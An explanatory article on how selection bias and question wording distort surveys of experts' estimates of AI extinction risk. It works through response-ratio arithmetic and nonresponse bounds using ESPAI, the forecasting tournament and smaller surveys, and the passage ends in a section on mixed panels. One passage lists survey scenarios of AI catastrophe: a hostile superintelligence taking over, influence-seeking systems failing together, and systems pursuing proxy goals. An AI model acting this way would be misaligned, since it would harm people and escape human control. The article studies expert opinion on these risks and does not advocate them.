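# Selection bias in surveys and interviews of experts on AI risk

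## What an expert survey on AI risk measures, and where selection enters

Most claims about what experts think of AI risk come from surveys and interviews in which researchers ask specialists how likely advanced AI is to cause serious harm, including human extinction. Selection bias distorts the results when the people who answer differ systematically from the people whose views the study is meant to describe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a months-long forecasting exercise, illustrates how much the choice of people can matter. Its organisers put the same question to subject specialists and to superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much.

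*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) adds medians for two more groups from the tournament, 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risk and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. So anyone quoting "the expert view" has several numbers to choose from, and choosing one amounts to a claim about who the experts are.

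### From a population to a headline

Suppose a team wants to know what AI researchers think about extinction. It chooses as its target population, the whole group whose views the study claims to describe, everyone who does AI research for a living, about 50,000 people (an invented figure). That choice determines whose views the results can describe. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list kept by the research organisation AI Impacts, separates six surveys of AI experts from two surveys of AI safety and governance experts. One of those two went to 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. That rate is high for a survey of specialists and is good evidence that the answers reflect the views of prominent safety researchers, but it is no evidence about AI researchers in general, who were not the target.

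Nobody has a list of all 50,000, so the team uses a list it can get, of 20,000 people who recently published at six leading AI venues and have working email addresses. This list is the sampling frame. The other 30,000 have no chance of taking part, and the distortion that arises because the frame leaves out part of the target population is called coverage error. As Bit by Bit's *Representation* explains, leaving people out causes a problem when they differ systematically from the people on the list. The textbook's example is the *Literary Digest* poll before the American presidential election of 1936. The magazine built its frame mainly from telephone directories and car registries, which over-represented wealthier people during the Great Depression, and wealthier people leaned towards Alf Landon, who lost. In the imaginary AI survey, the missing people include engineers at AI companies who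 do not publish. They might be more alarmed than the academics, because of what they see at work, or more relaxed, because they are comfortable with what they build, and the team cannot tell which from the frame.

The team then chooses whom to invite. Each person on the list has a known chance of selection if the team invites everyone or a random sample, but not if it invites people it considers important. The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), the rulebook for surveys by US federal agencies, counts random, systematic and stratified sampling as probabilistic methods, but not convenience, judgement or snowball sampling (in which participants recommend further participants). A margin of error has a clear meaning only for probabilistic samples.

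Of the 20,000, 3,000 take part. The other 17,000 are cases of unit nonresponse: the team invited them and they did not take part at all. This produces bias only if the people who stayed away hold different views from the people who answered, and it is easy to tell a story in either direction. A researcher who worries about extinction may be glad that somebody finally wants to know. One who thinks the whole subject silly may delete the email, but so may one who is badly worried and has no patience left for questionnaires. (The vocabulary is a mess here. Grace and colleagues write of "participation bias" and "response bias" for this problem, while the Office of Management and Budget keeps "response bias" for errors in the answers themselves.)

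Some of the 3,000 then drop out before the end or leave the question about extinction blank, which brings the count down to 2,700. This is item nonresponse, and it is usually the smaller loss. In the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs, Grace and colleagues report that 15% of the people they contacted took part and 95% of those finished. A year earlier, the figures were 17% and 73%. But even a small loss can fall unevenly across opinions, because someone who thinks it meaningless to put a percentage on human extinction may skip that question and answer all the others.

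Finally, the team writes its headline: "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%." The headline describes about 50,000 people, of whom 2,700, roughly one in nineteen, answered. Good polls use far smaller fractions, so the ratio doesn't prove the figure wrong. But the headline rests on an assumption at every step, and the distortions can add up or cancel. If the frame leaves out worried engineers but worried academics are more likely to respond, the figure could be nearly right by accident. A reassuring check on who replied also doesn't show who was missing from the original list.

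### Errors that have nothing to do with who answered

Survey researchers distinguish selection bias from other sources of error. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* divides survey errors into problems of representation, which concern who the researcher talks to, and problems of measurement, which concern what the researcher learns from them. Selection bias is a problem of representation, while question wording, which can greatly affect answers about AI risk, is a problem of measurement.

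Randomly assigning participants to different versions of a question isolates the effect of wording. ESPAI did this when it asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the participants gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. In 2023, the point at which the chance reaches 50% was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Selection cannot explain this gap, because participants from the same pool were assigned to the two formats at random. The tournament, by contrast, put the same question to different groups of people. Grace and colleagues also cite a much larger wording effect reported by the tournament's organisers. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower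 when they had first seen example odds of rare events. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but nobody should assume that they are immune.

Estimates also depend on how a survey defines the bad event, even when the same people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction by then at 6%, counting all causes.

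Most pairs of surveys differ in both their respondents and their questions, so they are hard to compare. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". These percentages don't show whether the linguists were more pessimistic than the professors, because the same person could hold both opinions if they thought a catastrophe was plausible but unlikely.

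Even with a perfect list and a reply from every person drawn, two random samples would give slightly different results because they contain different people. This is random sampling error. *Standard Definitions* (2011), the manual of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes the margin of sampling error as relatively easy to calculate and the influence of question wording as harder to ascertain. For a percentage p among n randomly drawn respondents, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of roughly 2,700 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The formula gives a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way, which looks precise but covers only random sampling error.

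That precision depends on the respondents being a random draw from the field, which selection puts in doubt. Bit by Bit describes running the same survey 1,000 times. The scatter among the results is variance, and the distance between their average and the truth is bias. Recruiting more people reduces the variance but not the bias, so ten times as many replies from an unrepresentative pool only give a more precise estimate of that pool's views.

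Small groups, such as those in the tournament, have the opposite problem. The 95% interval is 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median of 3%, and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The intervals overlap slightly, so "eight times as much" is a rough figure even without considering how the organisers found their experts.

### A representative sample can still be wrong

A better sample can improve an estimate of what a group believes, but it does not show whether the belief is true. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this about their own respondents, who are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Their survey asked some participants when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two milestones sound close to identical, yet the 50% dates were 2047 and 2116. If they are the same event, at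 least one of those dates is a poor guide to it, and a census of every AI researcher alive would presumably have produced much the same gap.

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have known answers, so the forecasts can be checked. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for domain experts, so both groups underestimated how fast the field would move, with superforecasters further off. Including more specialists might have made the 8.6% figure a better estimate of what specialists believed in 2022, but it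 would have improved the forecast only if the added specialists knew something the others did not.

This record does not settle the larger dispute in the experts' favour. Over the 38 questions resolved so far, which also cover climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own domains were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zber between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results rule out neither the 0.38% estimate nor the 3% estimate. Karger and colleagues add that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events, and human extinction has no precedent.

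The independence runs the other way too. Superforecasters represent no profession, and nothing prevents them from being right.

### Median, mean and the share above a threshold

The same survey answers can be summarized correctly in ways that give readers very different impressions. If five respondents put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, the mean is 15.2%, and the share who gave at least 10% is 40%.

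| Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5, 10, 60 | 5% | 15.2% | 40% |
| 0, 1, 5, 10, 100 | 5% | 23.2% | 40% |
| 5, 10, 60 (the two least worried do not reply) | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 0, 1, 5 (the two most worried do not reply) | 1% | 2% | 0% |

In the second row, the most worried person's answer rises from 60% to 100%. The mean rises by eight points because it depends on the size of every answer, and this one now makes up 100 of the 116 points in the sum. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it stays the same because the highest answer is still the highest. The threshold share doesn't change either, since it only counts how many answers are above the threshold.

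This is why people recommend the median as the robust choice. It is robust to a single extreme respondent, but the last two rows show that it protects much less against selection, because the median shifts when people at one end of the range don't take part.

The threshold share can depend on whether it includes answers exactly at the threshold. People like round numbers, so many can answer exactly 10%, which counts as "at least 10%" but not as "more than 10%". Among the five original respondents, the share is 40% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results, saying once that 41% to 51% of participants in their direct questions about extinction gave at least a 10% chance, and once that they gave a greater than 10% chance.

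Different summary statistics can show different trends in the same survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

### Why the sample matters outside statistics

People cite figures like these in arguments about what governments should do, usually as evidence that experts agree. Grace and colleagues introduce theirs by noting that decision-makers are working on AI policy, and conclude that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had published a survey under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". A single survey can be used to support either position, since the ESPAI round in which 38% gave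 at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes is also the one in which 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

A claim that a field agrees, in either direction, holds only if the people who answered are representative of those who did not. Some uses of the numbers don't require this. The blogger Scott Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Extinction Tournament*, he took up the tournament's much lower figures as possible good news and asked whether there was any reason to doubt them. He was treating the participants as good forecasters, and for that purpose their track record matters more than whether they resemble their profession.

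## How far a skewed sample can move the result

Some claims depend on the respondents being representative of their profession, and simple arithmetic shows how wrong those claims could be. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and about 40% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Nobody knows what the other 85% think, but we can calculate how different their views would have to be for the 40% to be misleading.

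### Two formulas for one bias

The share of concerned people in the whole invited group is an average of two shares, the one among people who answered and the one among people who did not, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Subtracting that average from the respondents' share gives the first standard formula:

bias = (1 − r) × (y_R − y_N)

Nonresponse bias in a survey average equals the nonresponse rate times the difference between the average among respondents and the average among nonrespondents. If 15% of researchers respond, and 40% of respondents but only 30% of nonrespondents are concerned about AI risk, the bias is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 percentage points, and the true share is 31.5%. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), a paper on surveys that companies run inside their own products, notes that results become more vulnerable to bias as the difference grows or the response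 rate falls. Its case study had a response rate of about 0.6%.

The same formula applies to coverage error. In the imaginary survey from earlier, the list used for sampling held 20,000 of 50,000 researchers, so it missed a proportion of 0.6. If concern is ten percentage points more common on the list than off it, the survey would overstate concern by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points even if everyone on the list replied.

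The second formula starts from the idea that each invited person has some probability of answering:

bias ≈ Cov(ρ, y) / ρ̄

The symbol ρ stands for a person's probability of answering, ρ̄ for its mean across the invited group, and Cov for the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) splits the covariance into the correlation between response probability and opinion, multiplied by the spread of each. If opinion has nothing to do with willingness to answer, the correlation is zero and so is the bias, even at a 5% response rate. (The sign is ≈ because this version describes the average error over many repetitions of a survey, and any single survey will differ a little.)

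The two formulas give the same answer in this example. Suppose 30.8% of the invited researchers are concerned and each of them has a 19.5% chance of answering, while everyone else has a 13% chance. The response rate is then 15%, and 40% of the respondents are concerned, as in the survey. Among the nonrespondents, 29.14% are concerned, so the first formula gives 0.85 × 10.86 = 9.2 points. The second formula divides the covariance, 0.0138, by the response rate, 0.15, which gives 0.092, or 9.2 points.

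### From the reported share to the true one

Both formulas are hard to apply because the researchers don't know y_N or anyone's ρ. The response ratio, k, is easier to think about. It is the probability that someone with a given view takes part, divided by the probability that someone without that view does. In the example, k is 19.5 / 13 = 1.5.

Let p be the true share of concerned people among those invited and q the share among those who answered. The number of answers from concerned people is proportional to kp, and the number from everybody else is proportional to 1 − p. So

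q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = q / (q + k(1 − q)).

The table applies this to the rounded 40%, and to 38% and 51%, the lowest and highest shares that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 using different wordings of the question.

| Response ratio k | True share if the survey reports 38% | If it reports 40% | If it reports 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 34% |
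| 1.5 | 29% | 31% | 41% |
| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 40% | 51% |
| 1/1.5 | 48% | 50% | 61% |

In the last row, unconcerned experts are more likely to respond, so the survey understates concern. People who dismiss the survey tend to overlook this possibility. A response ratio of 1.5 in either direction moves the result by about ten points, while the choice of question, shown in the columns, moved it by 13.

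A skewed sample also shifts the median. If people above the true median are k times as likely to respond as people below it, they make up k / (1 + k) of the respondents, so the true median falls at the 1 / (1 + k) point of the reported answers. For k = 1.5, that is the 40th percentile. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the 45th percentile on one set of extinction questions in 2023 was 5%, the same as the median. A k of up to about 1.2 would therefore not have changed the reported median, probably because so many people answer exactly 5%.

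### How large could the ratio be?

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called lilly objected to the response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently from those who responded.

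Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how large lilly thought the bias was. He estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, their true share would be about 20% rather than 40% (the formula gives 18%). He found a ratio of 3 implausible and said that even 2 would surprise him. The invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI, and he saw no obvious way for views on extinction to have a huge effect on who accepted. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were ratios of around 1.5. He would start from a ratio of that size, which puts the true share at perhaps 30% or 50%, depending on the direction of the bias. He also mentioned the "piranha problem", a statistician's argument that an outcome can't have many large, independent causes. If one loosely related opinion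 doubled people's willingness to answer, dozens of other traits should have effects as large, which the argument rules out.

In reply, lilly agreed that the vague invitation was the right choice but doubted that it settled much. Response rates below roughly 70% generally raise concerns about nonresponse bias, lilly wrote, and some leading medical journals ask for more than 60%, so at 15% "you really cannot rule this out". Respondents probably earn less than nonrespondents, and so are probably younger and more often academics. They are also more likely to know the earlier AI Impacts surveys. Grace had asked why lilly had the impression that the field was unconcerned. Lilly cited conversations with two friends who are computer science professors, and did not expect this to persuade anyone else.

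Neither Christiano nor lilly had a measurement of the effect. Christiano said he had seen no literature that would help estimate it, and lilly never named a ratio. But their arguments are about different things, and both are partly right. The response rate does not appear in the formula for p, so a low rate does not by itself bias the result. A high rate does limit k, the ratio of the concerned group's response rate to that of the rest. If 70% of the invited people answer and 40% of those who answer are concerned, the concerned can't have been more than 1.7 times as likely to answer as the rest, because too few nonrespondents are left for a bigger gap. At a 15% response rate, the limit is about 10. The survey's response rate therefore can't rule out a ratio of 3, which supports lilly, and Christiano needs his other arguments to show that such a ratio is unlikely.

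Further arithmetic supports Christiano's view, because a response ratio of 1.5 between demographic groups produces a much smaller ratio between opinions. In a hypothetical example, half the invited researchers are academics and half work in industry, academics are 1.5 times as likely to answer, and 45% of academics and 35% of industry researchers are concerned. The true share is 40% and the survey reports 41%, so k, the response ratio between concerned and unconcerned people, is only 1.04. Youth, low pay and academic jobs can hardly produce a ratio of 2 in this way. The opinion itself, or something closely tied to it, would have to affect the decision to answer, and only familiarity with the earlier surveys looks like a candidate among the items on lilly's list. A range from 1/1.5 to 1.5 seems a reasonable working assumption for a survey with a vague invitation, though nobody has shown that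 k stays inside it.

### The tipping ratio

Headlines often turn on the word "most", so it is useful to know how much selection would make it false. Setting p to one half in the formula gives the tipping ratio, the response ratio at which a reported majority would no longer be a majority in the invited group:

tipping ratio = q / (1 − q)

The tipping ratio is 1.04 for the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome under one wording, so that majority disappears if concerned researchers were 4% more likely than others to take part. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The tipping ratio for that majority is 2.1, meaning optimists would have to be more than twice as likely as others to answer for it to disappear. The ratio is 2.6 for the 72% of computer science professors who were somewhat or extremely optimistic in a different 2023 survey.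 It takes more bias to overturn these optimistic majorities only because they are larger. Optimists also have reasons to answer a survey about progress in AI, so they too could be overrepresented.

For thresholds other than one half, the required ratio of response rates is the odds of the reported share divided by the odds of the threshold. To bring 40% down to 10%, concerned researchers would have to be (0.4/0.6) / (0.1/0.9) = 6 times as likely to answer as the others. So the claim that more than one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted give extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance is well supported, but the claim that most of them do is not.

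### Bounds that assume nothing

A reader who distrusts every guess about k can do without one. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) work out what an election poll establishes when the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't answer. The possibilities range from none of those people sharing the view in question to all of them sharing it.

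In the AI survey, the concerned respondents are 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of everyone invited. If no nonrespondent is concerned, the true share is 6%. If every nonrespondent is concerned, it is 6% + 85% = 91%. The gap between these bounds equals the nonresponse rate, so a larger sample doesn't narrow it. Dominitz and Manski apply the method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The 1,532 registered voters who answered were about 1.4% of those the pollsters had called. Among supporters of the two main candidates, the conventional result was 54.4% for Donald Trump, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without assumptions about nonrespondents, it becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

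These bounds have the merit of separating what the data establish from what the analyst assumes. Anyone who wants a narrower range than 6% to 91% has to state an assumption about the nonrespondents, which others can then dispute. On their own, though, the bounds are of little use, because they include extreme cases that nobody believes. A true share of 6% would mean that every concerned researcher on the list answered the email, while fewer than one in ten of the rest did. A true share of 91% would mean that every unconcerned researcher answered, and that concerned researchers were 15 times less likely to. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts, the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for missing survey data in 1953, then abandoned them because they were so often very conservative. Manski revived the approach decades later, and the textbook describes it as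 powerful when combined with other assumptions.

Modest assumptions about nonrespondents narrow the range a lot. If nonrespondents are between zero and ten points less favourable to Trump than respondents, Dominitz and Manski's estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. In the AI survey, if the share of concerned people among nonrespondents is within ten points of 40%, the true share is between 31.5% and 48.5%. A response ratio between 1/1.5 and 1.5 gives nearly the same range. Weighting, which means counting some answers more than others to match known traits of the population, can't replace such an assumption. Dominitz and Manski show that it doesn't narrow the bounds when the analyst knows nothing about nonrespondents' opinions.

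### Why 2,778 answers can be worth 25

The 2023 ESPAI's margin of sampling error, 1.8 points either way, is small beside the 9.2 points of error that a response ratio of 1.5 produces, and more replies would shrink only the margin. (Only about a quarter of the 2,778 respondents saw the question about extinction within a hundred years, which widens the margin for that version to about 3.6 points.)

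The error from a skewed sample can be compared with the error from a smaller random sample. A random sample of n people has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.092 when p is 0.308 and n is 25. So, if k is 1.5, the 2,778 answers estimate the true share about as accurately as 25 answers from researchers drawn at random, all of whom reply. Even a response ratio of 1.1, which nobody would notice, makes the survey only about as accurate as 460 random answers.

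This is the bias-adjusted effective sample size, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng introduced in 2018. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) distinguishes it from an older measure with almost the same name, which counts only the precision lost through uneven weights and misses any bias that remains. Meng's version comes from an exact identity for the error of a sample average:

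error = (correlation between answering and opinion) × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n the number of answers, and σ the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For the AI example, the formula gives 0.084 × 2.38 × 0.46 = 0.092. A correlation of 0.084 is tiny by social science standards, but it is enough to make thousands of answers only about as accurate as a random sample of a couple of dozen.

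Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show how far a skewed sample can move a result, because they can be checked against official counts. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first doses. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and its intervals had contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The panel's organisers recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. It underrepresented people without a college degree, who were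 less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points, and its weighting didn't correct for education.

The problem is worse in large populations, where even a big sample is a small fraction of the whole. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a survey from the 2024 US presidential election in which the correlations were no larger than 0.01, and still finds that the effective sample size fell by more than 99% in the biggest states. AI Impacts has an advantage here because it heard from around one in seven of the people it contacted, and pollsters never get near that fraction of a state. Its disadvantage is that there is no official count of what AI researchers believe about extinction, so researchers can't work out the correlation afterwards as they can with votes and vaccinations. The figure of 25 is therefore only as reliable as the guess that k is 1.5.

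### One organisation's weight in a small survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the older organisations in the AI safety community, the people whose work or main interest is preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. He invited MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes to pass the survey on to colleagues working on such topics. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical research on AI safety. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%.

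Behind that mean are two very different groups. Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, the five from MIRI gave a mean of 70%, and the other 22 a mean of about 19%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many MIRI staff are in the sample:

| MIRI's share of the sample | Mean answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| 15% (its share of the people invited) | 26% |
| 19% (its share of respondents who named an employer) | 28% |
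| 33% (hypothetical) | 36% |

Each extra percentage point of MIRI staff in the sample raises the mean by about half a point, so a change in who responds could move the result from 26% to 36% without anyone changing their mind. Going by named employers, 5 of the 17 MIRI recipients answered, as did 22 of the roughly 100 others, a response rate 1.3 times as high for MIRI. This mild distortion, which Bensinger checked for himself, raised the mean by about two points.

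The 17 people who named no employer complicate this. For the overall mean to be 30%, they must have averaged about 33%, well above the non-MIRI group. People with alarming estimates may have preferred not to attach them to an employer, or some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If the 17 were a mix of MIRI and non-MIRI people with the same averages as those who named an employer, about five worked at MIRI. Ten of the 17 people invited from MIRI would then have responded, giving a response ratio of 1.7. The published answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

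The calculation also does not account for selection within each organisation. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so its researchers are either missing or among the 17. At OpenAI, a contact posted the survey in a channel with 85 members and told people to reply only if they matched the description, so the figure of 117 is partly a guess. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they responded, and that some may have been influenced by knowing that he puts a high probability on AI risk. That influence would be a measurement error, which changing MIRI's share would not correct.

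An earlier survey of much the same community gives a rough check on how much the mix of employers explains. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which drew 75 replies from 135 researchers in August 2020, covered more organisations, and only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer was from MIRI. Its mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%. Bensinger's second question, on the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, is the closer match, and respondents who named an employer gave a mean of about 37%. Cutting MIRI's share to one in 43 lowers that mean to 29%, so MIRI's weight accounts for somewhat more than half of the gap between the two surveys. The remaining six points must come from the other organisations on each list, from who replied within them, or from the questions. The 2020 survey offered a menu of probabilities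 with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger left a blank to fill in.

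## Deciding who counts as an expert

Rob Bensinger meant to survey only people who worked on long-term AI risk, yet one organisation's share of the replies could still move the average by several points. A team that wants to survey "AI experts" in general has a much wider choice of people. A professor of computer vision, an engineer who trains chatbots, an economist who studies automation and a philosopher who writes about extinction can all claim to be AI experts, though they know different things. No licensing body determines who qualifies, so each team makes that choice when it draws up its list.

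### Authors and fellows

Most survey teams start with people who have published papers at leading AI conferences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists seven earlier surveys that did this, including the 2023 ESPAI, which used six venues. This approach is easy to defend because conference proceedings are public and an accepted paper is evidence of technical skill. But it counts both a doctoral student with one paper and the head of a laboratory as experts, and it leaves out engineers whose employers keep their work unpublished, most people who work on AI policy, and safety researchers who write mainly for blogs and forums.

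A learned society offers a smaller and more senior list of experts. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 2019). AAAI Fellows are people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The survey's only question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we will achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

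Etzioni offered these figures to rebut surveys Bostrom had cited in which respondents were more worried, including one Bostrom had run with Vincent Müller. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Since 92.5% of the answers were either "never" or more than 25 years, he concluded that few of the people who should really know see AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligent AI would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and that people can consider a danger both distant and serious, as many do with climate change. Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted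 his answer as evidence that he was not worried. They added that the same data would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Etzioni's response, in November 2016, apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data, maintained that his article had supplied some, and left the remaining differences to time. A note from FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, adds that Dafoe and Russell's more detailed comparison found the two surveys' results similar. (Bostrom directed the institute and Dafoe was a research associate there, so it was hardly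 a neutral party, but anyone can check the wording of a one-question poll.)

Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, which is that even a perfect sample of Fellows could not have justified drawing a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. But sampling only Fellows was also a weakness, because the title usually takes a decade to earn. This excluded almost all younger researchers, including many who were then building the neural networks that have since come to dominate the field. Older researchers had seen earlier waves of excitement fail, which could have made them wiser about the new methods or slower to take them seriously.

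### Speakers at 21 conferences

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI experts for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to include people who apply, sell and criticise AI as well as those who study it, so they listed the US-based authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS, one of the main research conferences, a finance summit in New York, a meeting on language software in healthcare and two conferences on ethics and fairness. The search produced 8,377 names and 7,933 email addresses. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 people completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

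The first 600 invitations brought in very few experts. The team paused until the autumn term had started, rewrote the invitation to be more appealing and to stress the importance of the topic, and offered a $25 gift card to half of a batch of 400 people. It then included the card in the full launch. The two changes may attract different people, since stressing the topic appeals most to those who already have strong feelings about it, positive or negative, while money can bring in people who don't.

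Pollsters usually weight a sample to match a census, but there is no census of American AI experts. The Pew team therefore left the answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the experts who responded. The team still published a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points, as if the sample were random.

The respondents were rather academic for such a varied set of conferences. Two thirds worked at a college or university, 21% worked for a private company, and 40% were students. This is probably because research conferences publish the names of all their papers' authors, whereas trade shows name only their speakers.

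In the survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The majority among experts depends partly on the sample's gender balance. Men made up 74% of the respondents and women 21%, and the positive share was 63% among men and 36% among women. Shifting ten percentage points of the sample from men to women would lower the total by 2.7 points, and a sample that was half women would give 49.5%. Sector matters less, since swapping the shares of company staff and academics would raise the positive figure by about four points. The tipping ratio for the majority is 0.56/0.44, so mild selection on optimism itself could account for it if optimists were about 1.3 times as likely as other experts to be in the sample.

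### People who work on AI risk

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. They invited people at about a dozen organisations, including MIRI and the academic machine-learning institute Mila, and some independent researchers. They mainly wanted to know how a catastrophe might come about, so they asked participants to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among five explanations and an "other" option. The explanations were a single hostile superintelligence that takes over the world, many AI systems that seek influence and then fail together, AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of the ones people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

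Respondents as a group did not favor any of the five explanations. The median for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. But individual respondents disagreed a lot, since each explanation got 70% or more from at least one of them. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey's public summary omits how likely the group thought a catastrophe was overall, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports this from the unpublished results. The median estimate was about 10%, or about 5% for the next fifty years, and it rose to about 25% assuming nobody makes a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

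A median of 10% is lower than many readers would guess for people who have made AI risk their career. It is twice the 5% median that respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave for extremely bad outcomes, though the wording and the dates differ.

The mix of people within this frame also affects the results. According to Astral Codex Ten, respondents in government and policy tended to worry more about war and misuse, while technical people tended to worry more about optimisation problems that go unsolved. The differences were roughly 10% versus 15%, so a list with more lawyers would have produced a somewhat different ranking of dangers.

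### Mixed panels

Some teams invite several kinds of expert and compare them. Some of these panels are small, such as a 2025 Delphi panel (a format in which experts revise their answers over several rounds), and others include hundreds of people.

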